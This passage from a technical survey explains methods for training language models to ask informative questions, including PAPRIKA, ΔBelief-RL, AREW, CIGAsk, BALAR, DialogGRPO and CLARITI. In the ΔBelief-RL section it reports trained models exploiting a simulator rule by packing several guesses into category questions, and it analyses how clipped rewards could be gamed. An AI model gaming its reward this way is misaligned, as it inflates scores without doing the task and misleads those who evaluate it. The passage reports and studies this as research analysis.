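where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how much a given difference counts. The third objective, RPO, adds the first two together:

RPO = DPO + α × SFT, with α = 1.

Training maximises the average of these quantities over the dataset, or equivalently minimises their negatives as losses. Tajwar and colleagues run the supervised stage first, then continue with RPO on the pairs.

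All the sums run over the model's own tokens, including any reasoning it wrote before a move. The environment's replies remain in the history hₜ, where they affect which move makes sense, but the sums exclude their tokens. Including them would also train the model to predict the answerer's "yes" and "no", which isn't part of playing well.

### A win in 8 turns against a win in 17

Suppose Llama found the same secret word in 8 turns in one game and 17 in another, and both games opened with "Is it alive?" and got the same answer. That question has the same history and the same probability in both games, so its terms cancel in Δ(winner) − Δ(loser) and it contributes nothing to the DPO update. The games differ from the second turn on, and DPO pushes up the probability of all seven remaining moves in the short game and pushes down all sixteen in the long one. It therefore reinforces even a pointless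 question if it appears in the short game, and penalizes a clever one in the long game. Rewarding individual turns is one attempt to fix this.

If the model still matches the frozen copy, both Δs are zero, so σ is 0.5 and the objective is log 0.5 = −0.69. After some updates, Δ(winner) might be +4 and Δ(loser) −6, a difference of 10. With β = 0.1, for example, this scales to 1, so σ is 0.73 and the objective has risen to −0.31. Further updates from this pair are now weaker, because their size is proportional to 1 − σ, which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.27.

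The score would also be −0.31 if Δ(winner) were −5 and Δ(loser) were −15, because DPO depends only on the gap between them. But the model would have become about 150 times less likely to play the winning game (e⁵ ≈ 148). This happens in practice, and researchers call it *unintentional unalignment*. PAPRIKA uses only one pair per task because using several pairs from the same task made the problem worse.

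The supervised term is meant to counteract it. If the winning game contains 160 of the model's tokens, the term changes by +4/160 = +0.025 in the first case and by −5/160 = −0.031 in the second. This makes the combined objective higher by 0.056 in the first case than it would otherwise be relative to the second. The difference is in the right direction, but it is small next to the 0.38 that DPO gained. In a comparison on four task groups, the preference stage raised success on all four above what supervised fine-tuning achieved alone, so the losing games carry useful information.

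### Results on the ten task groups

After training on all ten groups of tasks, the model's average success rate rose by 47% of its original value. An increase from 40% to about 59% would be a rise of that size. The tests used new tasks from the same groups, with four games per task.

The trained model also took fewer turns on average in all nine groups where the number of turns can vary. These averages include lost games, which presumably count at or near the turn limit, so some of the drop may reflect the higher success rate.

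Two published games show the change. With "orca" as the secret animal, the original Llama began by asking about four legs and flying. It later asked whether the animal was a human, although it already knew that the animal lived in water, and it failed in all four attempts. The trained model established in three questions that the animal was a mammal that lived in salt water, but still went on to ask whether the animal was a shark. In another game, the trained model found a mathematical concept in eight turns, while the original model used up questions on whether the concept was a kind of rock. The researchers chose these examples, so they can't be used to measure the improvement.

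General abilities changed little across six standard benchmarks. The conversation test MT-Bench rose from 7.88 to 8.14, and the instruction-following test IFEval rose from 84.4 to 85.4. MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, fell from 46.7 to 46.2. The science test GPQA fell from 33.5 to 32.8, which is within its margin of error.

### Games left out of training

The bandit task gives the clearest result among the tests that leave one task group out of training. After training on the other nine groups, the model named the best of five arms in 62.25% of games, up from 42.25%. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The evaluation used four games on each of 100 random arm settings, so the 20-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

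Two things complicate this result. First, the games were fairly easy. The best arm paid out 60 to 70% of the time, while the other arms' rates ranged from 0% to a maximum of 30 or 40%. Pulling each arm four times and naming the one with the best average would give the right answer in about 76% of games, so the trained model still did worse than a very simple strategy.

The other is formatting. In the six groups that a program runs, the model has to mark off its reasoning and its answer in a fixed format, and a single badly formatted reply loses the game. A bandit game has 21 replies, so a model that got the format wrong 2% of the time would lose 35% of its games for that reason alone (1 − 0.98²¹). Five of the nine training groups use the same format, so part of the transfer to the bandit could come from practice with it. That can't explain the gains in twenty questions, guess my city, customer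 service or murder mystery, which don't use this format.

Success also rose on the other groups in the published selection of leave-one-out tests, though only minimally on Mastermind. Tajwar and colleagues expect that some groups will show no transfer or even get worse, and they suggest that training on more groups would help. A less demanding test of transfer changed Wordle to use words of four letters or of six to ten, with ten guesses. The model trained on all ten groups, which included five-letter Wordle, also beat the original model on these versions.

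They also tried the trained model on the standard bandit from the 2024 experiment, where exploring means giving up reward. It lost less reward than the original Llama when there were few arms, but the advantage disappeared as the number of arms grew and careful exploration became more necessary. The comparison is only a partial test of exploration, because a model can also score better by settling sooner on an arm that happens to be good.

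### What the starting model has to supply

Selecting from a model's own games can only strengthen play that the model already produces sometimes. In Mastermind, for example, Llama won at least one of a hundred attempts on 38.9% of the secret codes. If all codes were equally hard, that would mean it won about one game in 200. The other 61% of codes provided no wins to learn from, even if the lost games contained good guesses.

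Lin and colleagues cite a 2% success rate on Mastermind as an example of PAPRIKA's weak performance in some environments. The turn limit doesn't explain the low rate. The player has twelve guesses to find one of 10,000 possible four-digit codes, and eliminating 57% of the remaining codes with each of the first eleven guesses is enough to know the answer by the twelfth. The 2% isn't comparable to Lin and colleagues' own Mastermind results, because their version has 120 codes and three guesses.

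The researchers trained only Llama, so other starting models might gain more or less. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B both did worse than Llama on the three task groups used to compare them.

The data are also limited by being *offline*, meaning that Llama played all the games in the main dataset before its weights changed. Training changes how the model plays, so it may start making mistakes that the recorded games don't contain. Online reinforcement learning would collect new games as the model changes. Tajwar and colleagues expected it to work better but lacked the computing resources for it. DPO let them collect games and update the model on separate machines.

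In Minesweeper, the program places the mines only after the player's first move, so two games of the same task can have different boards. One game in a pair may then rank higher because its layout was easier. The researchers acknowledge that such pairs are technically invalid, but they saw no significant effect on performance.

### What the ranking rewards

The ranking doesn't score individual questions. A question affects it only by helping the model win the game, or win it sooner. This is enough to reward giving up immediate gains early in an episode, since games that open with questions that halve the remaining possibilities will tend to be the preferred ones in their pairs.

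The ranking discourages sacrificing one episode to do better in a later one. In the earlier example with 64 candidate words and one turn left, asking another question gave up the first game but improved the player's chances in the second. PAPRIKA counts a game that ends with a question as a failure, so that game can be the loser in a pair but never the winner. If it is paired with a game in which the player guessed correctly at that point, training makes the useful question less likely.

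The ranking also rewards luck. All twenty attempts are at the same hidden answer, and the fastest win may come from narrow questions that happened to fit it. For example, "Is it a fruit?" is a very good first question if the word is "apple". Training on hundreds of different words offsets this, because the same question appears in losing attempts for other words. But making more attempts per word would increase the role of luck in selecting winners. With unlimited attempts, the fastest win for every word would be a correct guess on the first turn, and a model trained to copy those games would learn to guess blindly.

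Twenty attempts are far from that extreme, but luck may already account for some wins in Mastermind. A player who made twelve different random guesses per game, and played a hundred games on each code, would win at least once for 11% of the codes. Llama's 38.9% is well above that, so most of its wins must have depended partly on the feedback, but some of the winning games probably contain little worth copying.

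### Copying a known algorithm

An older approach avoids selection by having the model imitate a player that is known to explore well. In *EVOLvE*, Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) did this for bandits, with the upper-confidence-bound algorithm (UCB) as the expert. PAPRIKA's curriculum uses the same kind of rule to choose task groups, but *EVOLvE* applies it to the arms and their average rewards. They recorded runs of UCB and fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small commercial model from Google, to predict the algorithm's next pull from the history.

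Players were scored by win rate over 16 bandit tasks, meaning the share of comparisons with other models and methods in which a player earned significantly more reward. Training raised Flash's win rate from 27.7% to 65.6% when the model was given the plain history of pulls and rewards. That put it ahead of the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which reached 60.0% at best, but well behind UCB at 90.6%. The best training data were 50 runs on a hard bandit with twenty arms. Training on an easy bandit with five arms still carried over to hard ones with twenty, where Flash scored 48.4%, compared with 34.0% for the untrained model given a summary of its history.

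Unlike ranking, imitation can teach a model to give up early reward for information even if the model has never done so in a winning game. UCB spends many early pulls on arms that may turn out to be poor, and the imitation objective rewards the model for copying each of those pulls, regardless of what it earned. However, the model learns only the trade-off between information and reward that is built into UCB.

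Imitation also requires an expert to copy. Tajwar and colleagues train on the model's own games partly because most of their tasks have no known algorithm comparable to UCB. Imitation is still used where an expert is available. *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026) computes the optimal policy for each training task and fine-tunes a model on runs of that policy. An expert that uses the hidden facts to choose its moves doesn't need to search for them, so its runs contain no searching to copy. For example, an expert that already knows the secret word is "apple" would never ask whether it is alive.

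### Selecting by regret

Park, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, return to the model's own games but rank them by *regret*, the reward a player missed by not choosing the best option throughout. For a bandit with T rounds,

regret = T × (mean reward of the best arm) − Σₜ (mean reward of the arm chosen in round t).

The model plays each scenario several times, and the trainers use supervised fine-tuning to make the runs with the lowest regret more probable. The trainers then repeat the process with the updated model, so the data stay closer to its current play than PAPRIKA's do. They can calculate regret because they built the bandits and know each arm's true mean payout, which the model never sees while playing. Using these means instead of the actual payouts also keeps a lucky streak on a bad arm from looking like good play.

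Regret penalizes each exploratory pull, but PAPRIKA's bandit games do not. Suppose three arms give average rewards of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 per pull in a 25-round game. A player who tries each arm twice and then settles on the best has a regret of 2 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.2. A player who settles on the middle arm at once has a regret of 5. A player who happens to start with the best arm and never tries another has a regret of zero.

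So the best-ranked run need not contain any exploration. If the model played each bandit scenario often enough, the run with the lowest regret would be one that pulled the best arm in every round. A model trained only on such runs would have no examples of switching away from a bad arm. The effect is weaker with a modest number of runs per scenario, because the selected runs will often include some switching.

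Park and colleagues prove a more encouraging result for unlimited data, but for a different problem called *full-information* learning, in which the player finds out after each round what reward every option would have given. They show that a very simple transformer (the type of network behind most language models), trained to match the choice that turns out best in hindsight, ends up carrying out a known low-regret algorithm. The transformer can't foresee the best choice, so the closest it can come is to favor the options with the highest rewards so far. This works because the player gets the same information whatever it does. The proof does not cover bandits, where a player who never pulls an arm learns nothing about it.

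The experiments follow a similar pattern, with weaker evidence on bandits than on full-information tasks. On full-information tasks with 50 rounds, training cut the average regret of Gemma-2-9b, a small open model from Google, from 28.5 to 12.1 for one type of reward and from 18.0 to 13.3 for another, but barely changed it for a third. For bandits, Gemma-2-9b and Qwen3-8B were trained on three-armed problems with 25 rounds, then tested on longer ones with a different distribution of rewards. Their regret grew more slowly than before training, and they were less likely to abandon the best arm permanently early in a run. But over 50 runs, a test comparing final regret before and after training gave p = 0.28 for each model, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

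PAPRIKA and regret-based selection keep or reject a whole run, including the reasoning the model wrote. But the model may not act on that reasoning. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 reasoned correctly about a bandit problem 87% of the time. In 58% of those cases, it still chose greedily, picking the best arm it had already tried when it should have explored. In the same study, reinforcement learning on the model's own reasoning and the resulting rewards reduced regret in the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions.

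## Rewarding individual questions

An outcome reward scores a whole game, so it can't show which questions helped. If a model asks nineteen good questions and then names the wrong word, training makes all twenty moves less likely. Researchers call this the *credit assignment* problem.

Playing more games averages out these errors, but slowly. Suppose one opening question leads to a win in 33% of games and another in 30%. The difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 1,900 games with each opening. A turn-level reward could reveal the better question much sooner if it measures something that matters for winning.

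### Reading progress from the model's beliefs

Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, take this score from the model they are training. Their method, ΔBelief-RL, relies on the trainers knowing the secret word in a game of twenty questions. After each answer, they add a short prompt beginning "Is the secret" and compute the probability that the model would continue with the true word. This probability is the model's belief, bₜ. The reward for the turn is

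ΔBeliefₜ = log(bₜ / bₜ₋₁).

The logarithm is natural, so doubling the belief earns a reward of 0.69, whether it rises from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%. For an ideal player with equally likely candidates, this reward is the realised information gain in different units. It therefore favours lucky questions, as PAPRIKA's ranking does.

Auzina and colleagues checked the measure in two ways before training on it. They computed the beliefs of two small Qwen3 models during games played by the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2. The small models' belief in the right word rose as a game went on, and rose more in games that DeepSeek won. They also had models propose eight questions per turn and asked the one that most raised belief in the right word, which improved success at every model size tested. The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the selection uses the secret word. If the word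 is "apple", the selection can favor "Is it a fruit?" because the answer will be yes.

The full reward for a turn is

rₜ = outcome + 0.1 × max(ΔBeliefₜ, 0) + penalties.

Every turn of the game receives the outcome reward, which is 2 for a win and 0 for a loss. The penalties are 0.05 per turn, 1 for a repeated question and 5 for an invalid one.

The model plays each word sixteen times, and GRPO computes a separate advantage for each turn. For example, it compares the fifth turn of one game with the fifth turns of the others. This provides a learning signal even when the model loses all sixteen games, where an outcome reward alone would provide none. A model that won 13% of its games on every word would lose all sixteen games for about one word in ten.

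The comparison is still imperfect. By the fifth turn, the model may have narrowed the word to a fruit in one game while still establishing whether it names a living thing in another. A question can then score well because of the state of the game when it was asked.

### What the belief reward added

Auzina and colleagues first fine-tuned the Qwen3 models on short games that Gemini 2.0 Flash had won, then trained them with reinforcement learning on 1,000 other words. The table gives average success over eight games for each unseen test word.

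| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO on outcomes | 16.5% | 24.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then ΔBelief-RL | 24.8% | 33.7% |

DeepSeek-V3.2, with about 670 billion parameters, won 14.4% of its games. Elsewhere the paper gives a win rate of 35.7% for the 4B model trained with ΔBelief-RL. The share of words that the 4B model guessed at least once in eight games rose less, from 59.1% with outcome-based GRPO to 64.0% with ΔBelief-RL, so much of the improvement came from winning more reliably on words it could already sometimes guess.

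The comparison with DeepSeek is less informative than the comparison between training methods. The simulated answerer counts any question that mentions the secret word as a win, even if the word is only an example. The trained models learned to ask whether the word was a vegetable "such as carrot, onion or potato", which tests a category and makes three guesses at once. The questioner's instructions don't mention this rule, so DeepSeek had no practice exploiting it. The model trained on outcomes could learn to exploit it, so comparing that model with ΔBelief-RL is fairer, although the two methods differ in both the belief reward and the turn-by-turn advantages.

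The gains also carried over to PAPRIKA tasks that the models had not trained on. In guess my city, the 4B ΔBelief model beat the outcome-trained one by 12.6 percentage points. Automatic checks in that task reject guesses that name several cities, so the advantage did not depend entirely on listing candidates. In customer service, the ΔBelief model led by 11.1 points. In one published example, the ΔBelief model traced a car's vibration to a worn engine mount in ten turns. The outcome-trained model spent its turns asking about the car's make and model, while the simulated customer kept switching between Honda and Toyota.

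The largest lead, 28.5 points, was in murder mystery. But the simulator's instructions let a detective continue after a wrong accusation, and the detective has twenty turns and at most five suspects. A model could succeed by accusing the suspects one after another, so this score is weaker evidence of better questioning.

Training games ended after twenty turns, but when Auzina and colleagues extended the test games to fifty, the 4B model's lead over the outcome-trained model grew from about 9 points to 26. The 4B model kept asking useful questions after turn twenty, while the outcome-trained model gained less from the extra turns.

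Of the weights tested for the belief reward, 0.1 worked best, and training collapsed at 0.5 and above. Single-turn belief changes ranged from about −22 to +24. At a weight of 0.1, the largest rise is worth 2.4, slightly more than the reward for winning. At 0.5 it is worth 12, so a model can earn far more from one jump in belief than from finding the word.

### Getting paid twice for the same progress

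Without clipping at zero, the belief rewards would depend only on where the game started and ended. The intermediate beliefs cancel:

log(b₁/b₀) + log(b₂/b₁) + … + log(b_T/b_T₋₁) = log(b_T/b₀).

Clipping prevents this cancellation. Suppose the belief rises from 0.01 to 0.02, falls back to 0.01 and returns to 0.02. The unclipped rewards are 0.69, −0.69 and 0.69, which add up to 0.69. With clipping, the fall gets a reward of 0 instead of −0.69, so the total is 1.39 and the model is rewarded twice for the same doubling.

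The penalties in ΔBelief-RL outweigh the extra reward from this particular detour. At a weight of 0.1, the second doubling adds 0.07, while the two additional turns subtract 0.10. But the extra reward grows with the size of the fall in belief, while the penalty stays the same. If belief fell by more than 1 on the logarithmic scale, to less than about 37% of its previous value, its recovery would add more than the extra turns subtract. A drop from 0.02 to 0.005 and back adds 0.14. The observed belief changes include much larger falls than this.

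Two things make it hard for a model to learn to lower its belief in the right word so that it can be rewarded when the belief rebounds. First, each turn's advantage uses only that turn's belief change and the game's outcome, so the turn that lowers belief isn't rewarded for the later rebound. Second, if the answers are truthful, a model that reasons perfectly can't lower its belief. The right word survives every answer while other candidates drop out, so its probability can only rise. Belief falls when an answer is wrong or the model misreads a correct one. The practical danger is that clipping rewards a belief that fluctuates for no good reason.

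Auzina and colleagues do not report such exploitation, and their trained models used fewer turns and repeated fewer questions. They also tried unclipped rewards, but training went worse because large negative values outweighed the reward for winning. Clipping made training more stable, but the clipped rewards no longer measured progress exactly.

### Information self-locking

Belief rewards are useful only if the model can learn from the answers it gets. When it can't, training with outcome rewards can lead to *information self-locking*, which Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*. In this state, the model is weak at both choosing informative questions (*action selection*) and updating correctly on the replies (*belief tracking*), and weakness in each ability stops the other from improving.

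Suppose a model asks a patient which medicines she takes. She says she has taken isoniazid, an antibiotic for tuberculosis, for six months, and this explains her symptoms. If the model doesn't make the connection, it gives the wrong diagnosis, and training makes the good question less likely. If it stops asking such questions, it gets fewer replies that could help it learn the connection.

Zou and colleagues tested the first half of this loop by keeping the questions fixed and changing what processed the replies. Informative questions were much more closely associated with success when a hand-written rule or a stronger model updated the beliefs than when the trained model did. The questions were valuable, but the reward didn't reflect their value because the trained model used the replies poorly.

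They tested the second half on the medical benchmark MediQ by replacing every patient reply with "Unknown". This lowered accuracy from 41.25% to 30.5% before reinforcement learning, and from 61% to 55.5% afterwards. Training had raised accuracy by almost 20 points and roughly halved the loss from removing the patient's replies. The model had become better at answering from the opening information and stuck more closely to its initial judgment.

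A theorem expresses the lock as a limit on how fast either ability can improve. Let I measure how much an ideal reasoner would learn from the model's questions, and C how much progress the model's own beliefs make. For a small training step of size η, the improvements satisfy approximately

gain in I ≤ η × α × C,

gain in C ≤ η × (β₁ × I + β₂ × C),

where α, β₁ and β₂ are positive constants that depend on the task. When I and C are both close to zero, so are both gains. The result depends on several assumptions about how beliefs and rewards are related. It also gives a minimum time to escape, so it doesn't show that a model stays locked forever.

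### Moving credit between turns

The remedy, called AREW, labels individual steps as helpful or unhelpful. A question gets +1 if it brings out new evidence and −1 if it doesn't. A belief update gets +1 if the model's stated confidence in the right answer rises and −1 if it falls. AREW then uses these labels to adjust the advantages within the episode. If three questions were helpful and two weren't, each helpful one gets a bonus proportional to 1/3 and each unhelpful one a deduction proportional to 1/2. The bonuses and deductions sum to zero, so the method moves credit between turns without changing the outcome reward.

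The labels only need to give the right direction. According to the theory, the extra improvement is proportional to 2 × accuracy − 1, with greater weight on steps that affect learning more. Labels that are right 75% of the time would give half the benefit of perfect labels, and random ones would give none. AREW also needs both helpful and unhelpful steps in the same episode. If every question is useless, it has no helpful one to move credit to.

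Zou and colleagues compared AREW with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, using the outcome reward alone. The success rates below are for Qwen2.5-7B. In the preference tasks, the model infers how much a user cares about different attributes by asking the user to compare items on two or three attributes at a time.

| Task | Outcome reward only | With labels for questions | With labels for questions and beliefs |
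|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, two attributes | 24.0% | 46.0% | 49.3% |
| Preferences, three attributes | 18.3% | 32.0% | 80.3% |
| MediQ | 50.5% | 57.3% | 61.3% |
| Troubleshooting, hard version | 21.3% | 36.0% | 42.3% |

On three-attribute preferences, most of Qwen's gain came from the belief labels, which suggests that poor belief tracking was limiting its performance. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 11% to 73% on the same task with question labels alone, and adding belief labels raised it only to 77.7%. The ability that limits performance therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

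A test with deliberately corrupted labels makes the exact size of these gains uncertain. On the three-attribute task, success fell from 80.3% to 40% when 10% of the labels were reversed, but was 65% when 20% were reversed. With half reversed, the labels contain no information, yet success was 30.3%, 12 points above ordinary PPO. This uneven pattern suggests that results vary widely between training runs. Such variation might explain a gain of 10 points but is unlikely to explain one of 62.

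AREW also raised the average reward of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.20 to 0.50 on a telecom customer-service benchmark. The failure under PPO was somewhat different there, as the model increasingly told the customer to carry out repairs and used its own diagnostic tools less. This solved some cases, but not those that required its own tools.

### Whose belief, and in what direction

ΔBelief-RL can run into one part of the locking problem because it measures beliefs in the model it is training. If the model can't interpret the isoniazid reply, its belief in the right diagnosis doesn't change, and the question gets no belief reward.

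Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, read the belief from a frozen reference model instead. Their method, CIGAsk, trains a model to ask for clarification when a question has several possible meanings. The reward for a clarifying question is

log P(right answer, with the user's reply) − log P(right answer, without the reply).

In one example, a user asks for an operating loss figure from a table that covers both 2018 and 2019. The user answers "Which period are you asking about?" with the year, which makes the right figure much more probable, but only repeats the request when asked "Could you provide more context?" CIGAsk limits the difference to between −0.5 and 2 and multiplies it by 0.3, so misleading exchanges still lower the reward. A separate reward of ±0.3 teaches the model when to ask, using labels that mark each question as ambiguous or clear.

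These two parts had fairly distinct effects on a financial question-answering benchmark. Without the reward for useful replies, the average answer score after a clarification fell from 0.768 to 0.700. Without the reward for deciding when to ask, the model asked for clarification on 17% of ambiguous questions, down from 87%.

When Li and colleagues replaced the frozen reference with the model being trained, the score after clarification fell to 0.359. They argue that the reward then drifts as the model changes, but they ran each configuration only once. ΔBelief-RL also uses the current model, yet it works well. Auzina and colleagues found that using a slowly updated copy instead made training worse, though they attribute this to large negative rewards. The two results show that the choice of reference can matter a great deal, but they don't establish that a frozen reference is better in general.

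Another option is to reward any reduction in uncertainty. *BALAR* (Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox, 2026) starts with a program that keeps explicit probabilities for hidden factors and selects the question expected to reveal most about them. It then uses the program's choices to train Llama-3.1-8B to question patients without running the program. In the reinforcement learning version, the reward for each question is the resulting fall in entropy over the possible diagnoses, divided by the largest possible entropy.

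This reward doesn't check whether belief moved towards the right diagnosis. The table compares it with the other two rewards for a case with four possible diagnoses, where any remaining probability is spread evenly. The values include each method's weights and limits, and assume all three methods use the same beliefs. Only the signs are comparable between columns.

| Change in belief | ΔBelief-RL | CIGAsk | BALAR |
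|---|---|---|---|
| From 25% each to 85% on the right diagnosis | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| From 25% each to 85% on a wrong diagnosis | 0 | −0.15 | 0.58 |
| From 85% on a wrong diagnosis to 25% each | 0.16 | 0.48 | −0.58 |

The more serious problem, shown in the last row, is that BALAR's reward penalizes a question when the reply corrects a confident mistake, because the correction increases uncertainty.

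The training still improved diagnostic accuracy. For each held-out patient, a separate model read the student's 25 questions and the replies, then chose a diagnosis. It was right in 67.5% of cases with the untrained student, 72.9% after supervised fine-tuning on the program's questions, 74.8% after preference training and 75.6% after reinforcement learning. The last two figures are too close to rank preference training and reinforcement learning confidently, because all 18 repetitions used the same 140 patients.

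Some of the gain may come from the student repeating questions less often. The untrained student typically asked two or three distinct questions in 25 turns, compared with about five after fine-tuning and seven after either of the other methods. Most of its turns were still repeats even after training.

### When the best question reveals nothing yet

These three rewards measure what a reply reveals immediately. Always asking the most informative next question is often a reasonable approach. Echarghaoui and colleagues prove that it obtains at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the information available from the best fixed set of the same number of questions. The proof assumes that, once the hidden state is known, the answer to one question doesn't help predict the answer to another.

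A small example shows what can happen without that condition. A machine has one of eight equally likely faults, and a technician may ask two questions before naming it. A yes-or-no question halves the list. Two such questions leave two faults, so the technician names the right one half the time.

The machine also displays a code from 1 to 8, whose meaning depends on which of eight equally likely versions the machine is. Without the version, any code could stand for any fault, and the version alone doesn't rule out any fault either. Together, the two replies identify the fault with certainty, so the best first question reveals nothing about the fault when the technician asks it.

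The immediate part of every reward described so far is higher for the yes-or-no test than for the version question. The test earns 0.07 from ΔBelief-RL, 0.21 from CIGAsk and 0.33 from BALAR's reinforcement learning, while the version question earns zero. BALAR's training rewards each question separately and has no outcome term, so nothing offsets this difference.

ΔBelief-RL also rewards the outcome, which can reverse the preference. Suppose that after learning the version, the model asks for the code in a fraction f of games, and otherwise uses a yes-or-no test and guesses among four faults. Its chance of winning is then f + (1 − f)/4. With a reward of 2 for winning, the version question has the higher expected outcome reward when f exceeds 33%. The belief reward for the yes-or-no test raises that threshold to 38%. An immediate reward with a small weight therefore does little harm once the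 model knows how to follow up. But if the model rarely follows up, training will discourage the version question before the model learns to make use of it.

BALAR's preference training behaves differently because it rewards information about all the hidden factors, including those that are not the answer. If the program lists the machine's version as a factor, asking for it reveals 3 bits, compared with 1 bit for the yes-or-no test, so the training would favor the right question here. But if the program also listed the casing's color as a factor, the training would equally favor asking which of eight colors it is, even if color had nothing to do with the fault.

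### Rewards that look ahead

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, include later turns in the reward for each question. They start from complete requests to a commercial assistant, such as a request for a five-point summary of an article, focusing on its economic implications. They then remove details until only "Help me work on this article" remains. The removed details form a list of facts that a model should recover.

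Their method, DialogGRPO, builds a map of possible conversations before training. At each point, a strong model that can see the missing facts proposes several questions, and a simulated user replies. Conversations that have recovered the same facts merge into one point on the map. The reward for a question is

average final score of sampled continuations + bonus for facts revealed now.

The final score measures how well the recovered facts cover those required for the answer, minus a penalty for each turn. Training compares questions proposed at the same point, which avoids ΔBelief-RL's problem of comparing turns from different situations.

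In the machine example, suppose the final score is the chance of naming the fault and both first questions receive the same immediate bonus. If half the sampled continuations ask for the code after learning the version, asking for the version has a lookahead value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 ≈ 0.63. The yes-or-no test has a value of 0.5, so DialogGRPO would favor asking for the version. Because DialogGRPO averages the sampled continuations rather than taking the best one, this result depends on enough of them including the right follow-up.

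It also requires the version to be on the list of missing facts. When a question reveals no listed fact, DialogGRPO assigns it the average lookahead value at that point, minus the penalty for a turn, without exploring what follows. A question that reveals little can therefore still earn credit, but only if it reveals something on the list.

Zhang and colleagues tested the lookahead part by removing it. Some of their incomplete requests hid only the user's goal, and others also hid details. The coverage score runs from 0 to 1.

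| Training reward | Coverage, goal hidden | Facts per question | Coverage, goal and details hidden | Facts per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Without lookahead | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Without immediate bonus | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

Without lookahead, the model recovered almost as many facts per question but gave less complete answers, as one would expect if it chose questions with quick returns and neglected where they led. The effects of lookahead and the immediate bonus aren't completely separate, since removing the bonus also lowered coverage when only the goal was hidden.

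Most of the improvement over the original Qwen3.5-27B came from supervised fine-tuning on the best conversations, before this choice of reward mattered. Fine-tuning raised coverage from 0.49 to 0.60 when the goal was hidden and from 0.38 to 0.63 when details were hidden too. The full method added 0.04 in each case. The model trained with it asked a question on 88 to 91% of incomplete requests, up from about 2%, but on only 5% of complete ones. The simulated user always cooperated, so real users would probably provide less information.

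DialogGRPO doesn't count rewards beyond the end of the conversation, so a question that would help only in a later attempt gets no credit for that benefit. ΔBelief-RL can reward such a question, even though its reward is immediate and doesn't depend on what happens later.

Suppose the earlier game has one turn left with 64 equally likely words, and the model's beliefs match these odds. A direct guess earns 2 × 1/64 = 0.03 on average for winning, plus less than 0.01 from the belief reward. Another question that halves the remaining words can't win, but it earns 0.07. ΔBelief-RL would therefore favor asking the question and losing, even though training includes no second attempt in which the model could use the information.

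## Training on clarification, diagnosis and debugging

Researchers have applied these training methods to practical tasks, where the hidden fact is a user's requirement, a patient's illness or a fault in code. A model may score higher after such training because it asks better questions, because it asks more questions before answering, or because it has practised the subject and does better with the same information.

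### Asking users what they left out

*Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B to ask about requirements that a user had not stated. The tasks came from writing assignments contributed by professionals in 25 fields. The model sees the goal and the input, such as a request for a maths plan and the relevant curriculum, but not the procedure an expert would follow or the specification for the finished document.

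Another language model plays the user and answers from the hidden text. The model can ask up to five questions. Each question receives a reward of 1 if the simulated user would cite at least one hidden sentence to answer it, and 0 otherwise.

GPT-4o wrote the final document for every model, so differences in quality came from the questions and answers. A judge model scored each document by the share of items it covered on a checklist drawn from the hidden specification. The trained model scored 0.65, compared with 0.50 before training and 0.51 when GPT-4o asked the questions. It beat OpenAI's o3-mini by 18%. Supervised fine-tuning on invented conversations lowered Qwen's score to 0.46. Since every model could ask at most five questions, most of the gain probably came from what the trained model asked.

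Three annotators also compared 30 pairs of outputs. They preferred the trained model's questions in 62% of comparisons and o3-mini's in 20%. For outlines of the finished document, the figures were 50% and 22%.

The questions are less reassuring. For the maths plan, o3-mini asked which topics to cover, while one of the trained model's questions began, "How can I structure lesson plans to build on existing knowledge". A teacher seeking help with the plan may not be able to answer that, but the simulated user can because it has the expert's procedure. The checklist comes from the same hidden text, so getting the simulated user to repeat that text raises both the reward and the final score.

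In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, to ask questions about bug reports with details removed. They included a check on whether users could answer the questions. GPT-5 played the user and answered from the original report. After one round of questions, a separate coding agent with fixed weights tried to repair the bug. The repair counted as successful if the repository's tests passed.

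CLARITI's training began with supervised fine-tuning and continued with GRPO. Its reward averages four scores, which favour questions that:

- ask for something the shortened report doesn't already contain
- refer to this bug in particular and don't repeat one another
- have an answer in the original report
- ask for the kinds of information most closely associated with successful repairs, above all error messages.

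The table gives results on 250 shortened reports.

| Source of questions | Bugs repaired | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| CLARITI, supervised fine-tuning only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| CLARITI, without the reward for answerable questions | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI, without the reward for useful kinds of information | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI, full reward | 36.8% | 3.0 |
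| None, but with the original report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI leads GPT-5 by three bugs, so the two are effectively tied, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. The version trained without the answerability reward asked 2.5 questions per report and achieved almost nothing, so asking questions is not enough by itself. It is unclear why that reward mattered so much, since removing it lowered the share of answerable questions only from 37% to 34%, which seems too little to explain a 12-point loss.

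### Taking a patient's history

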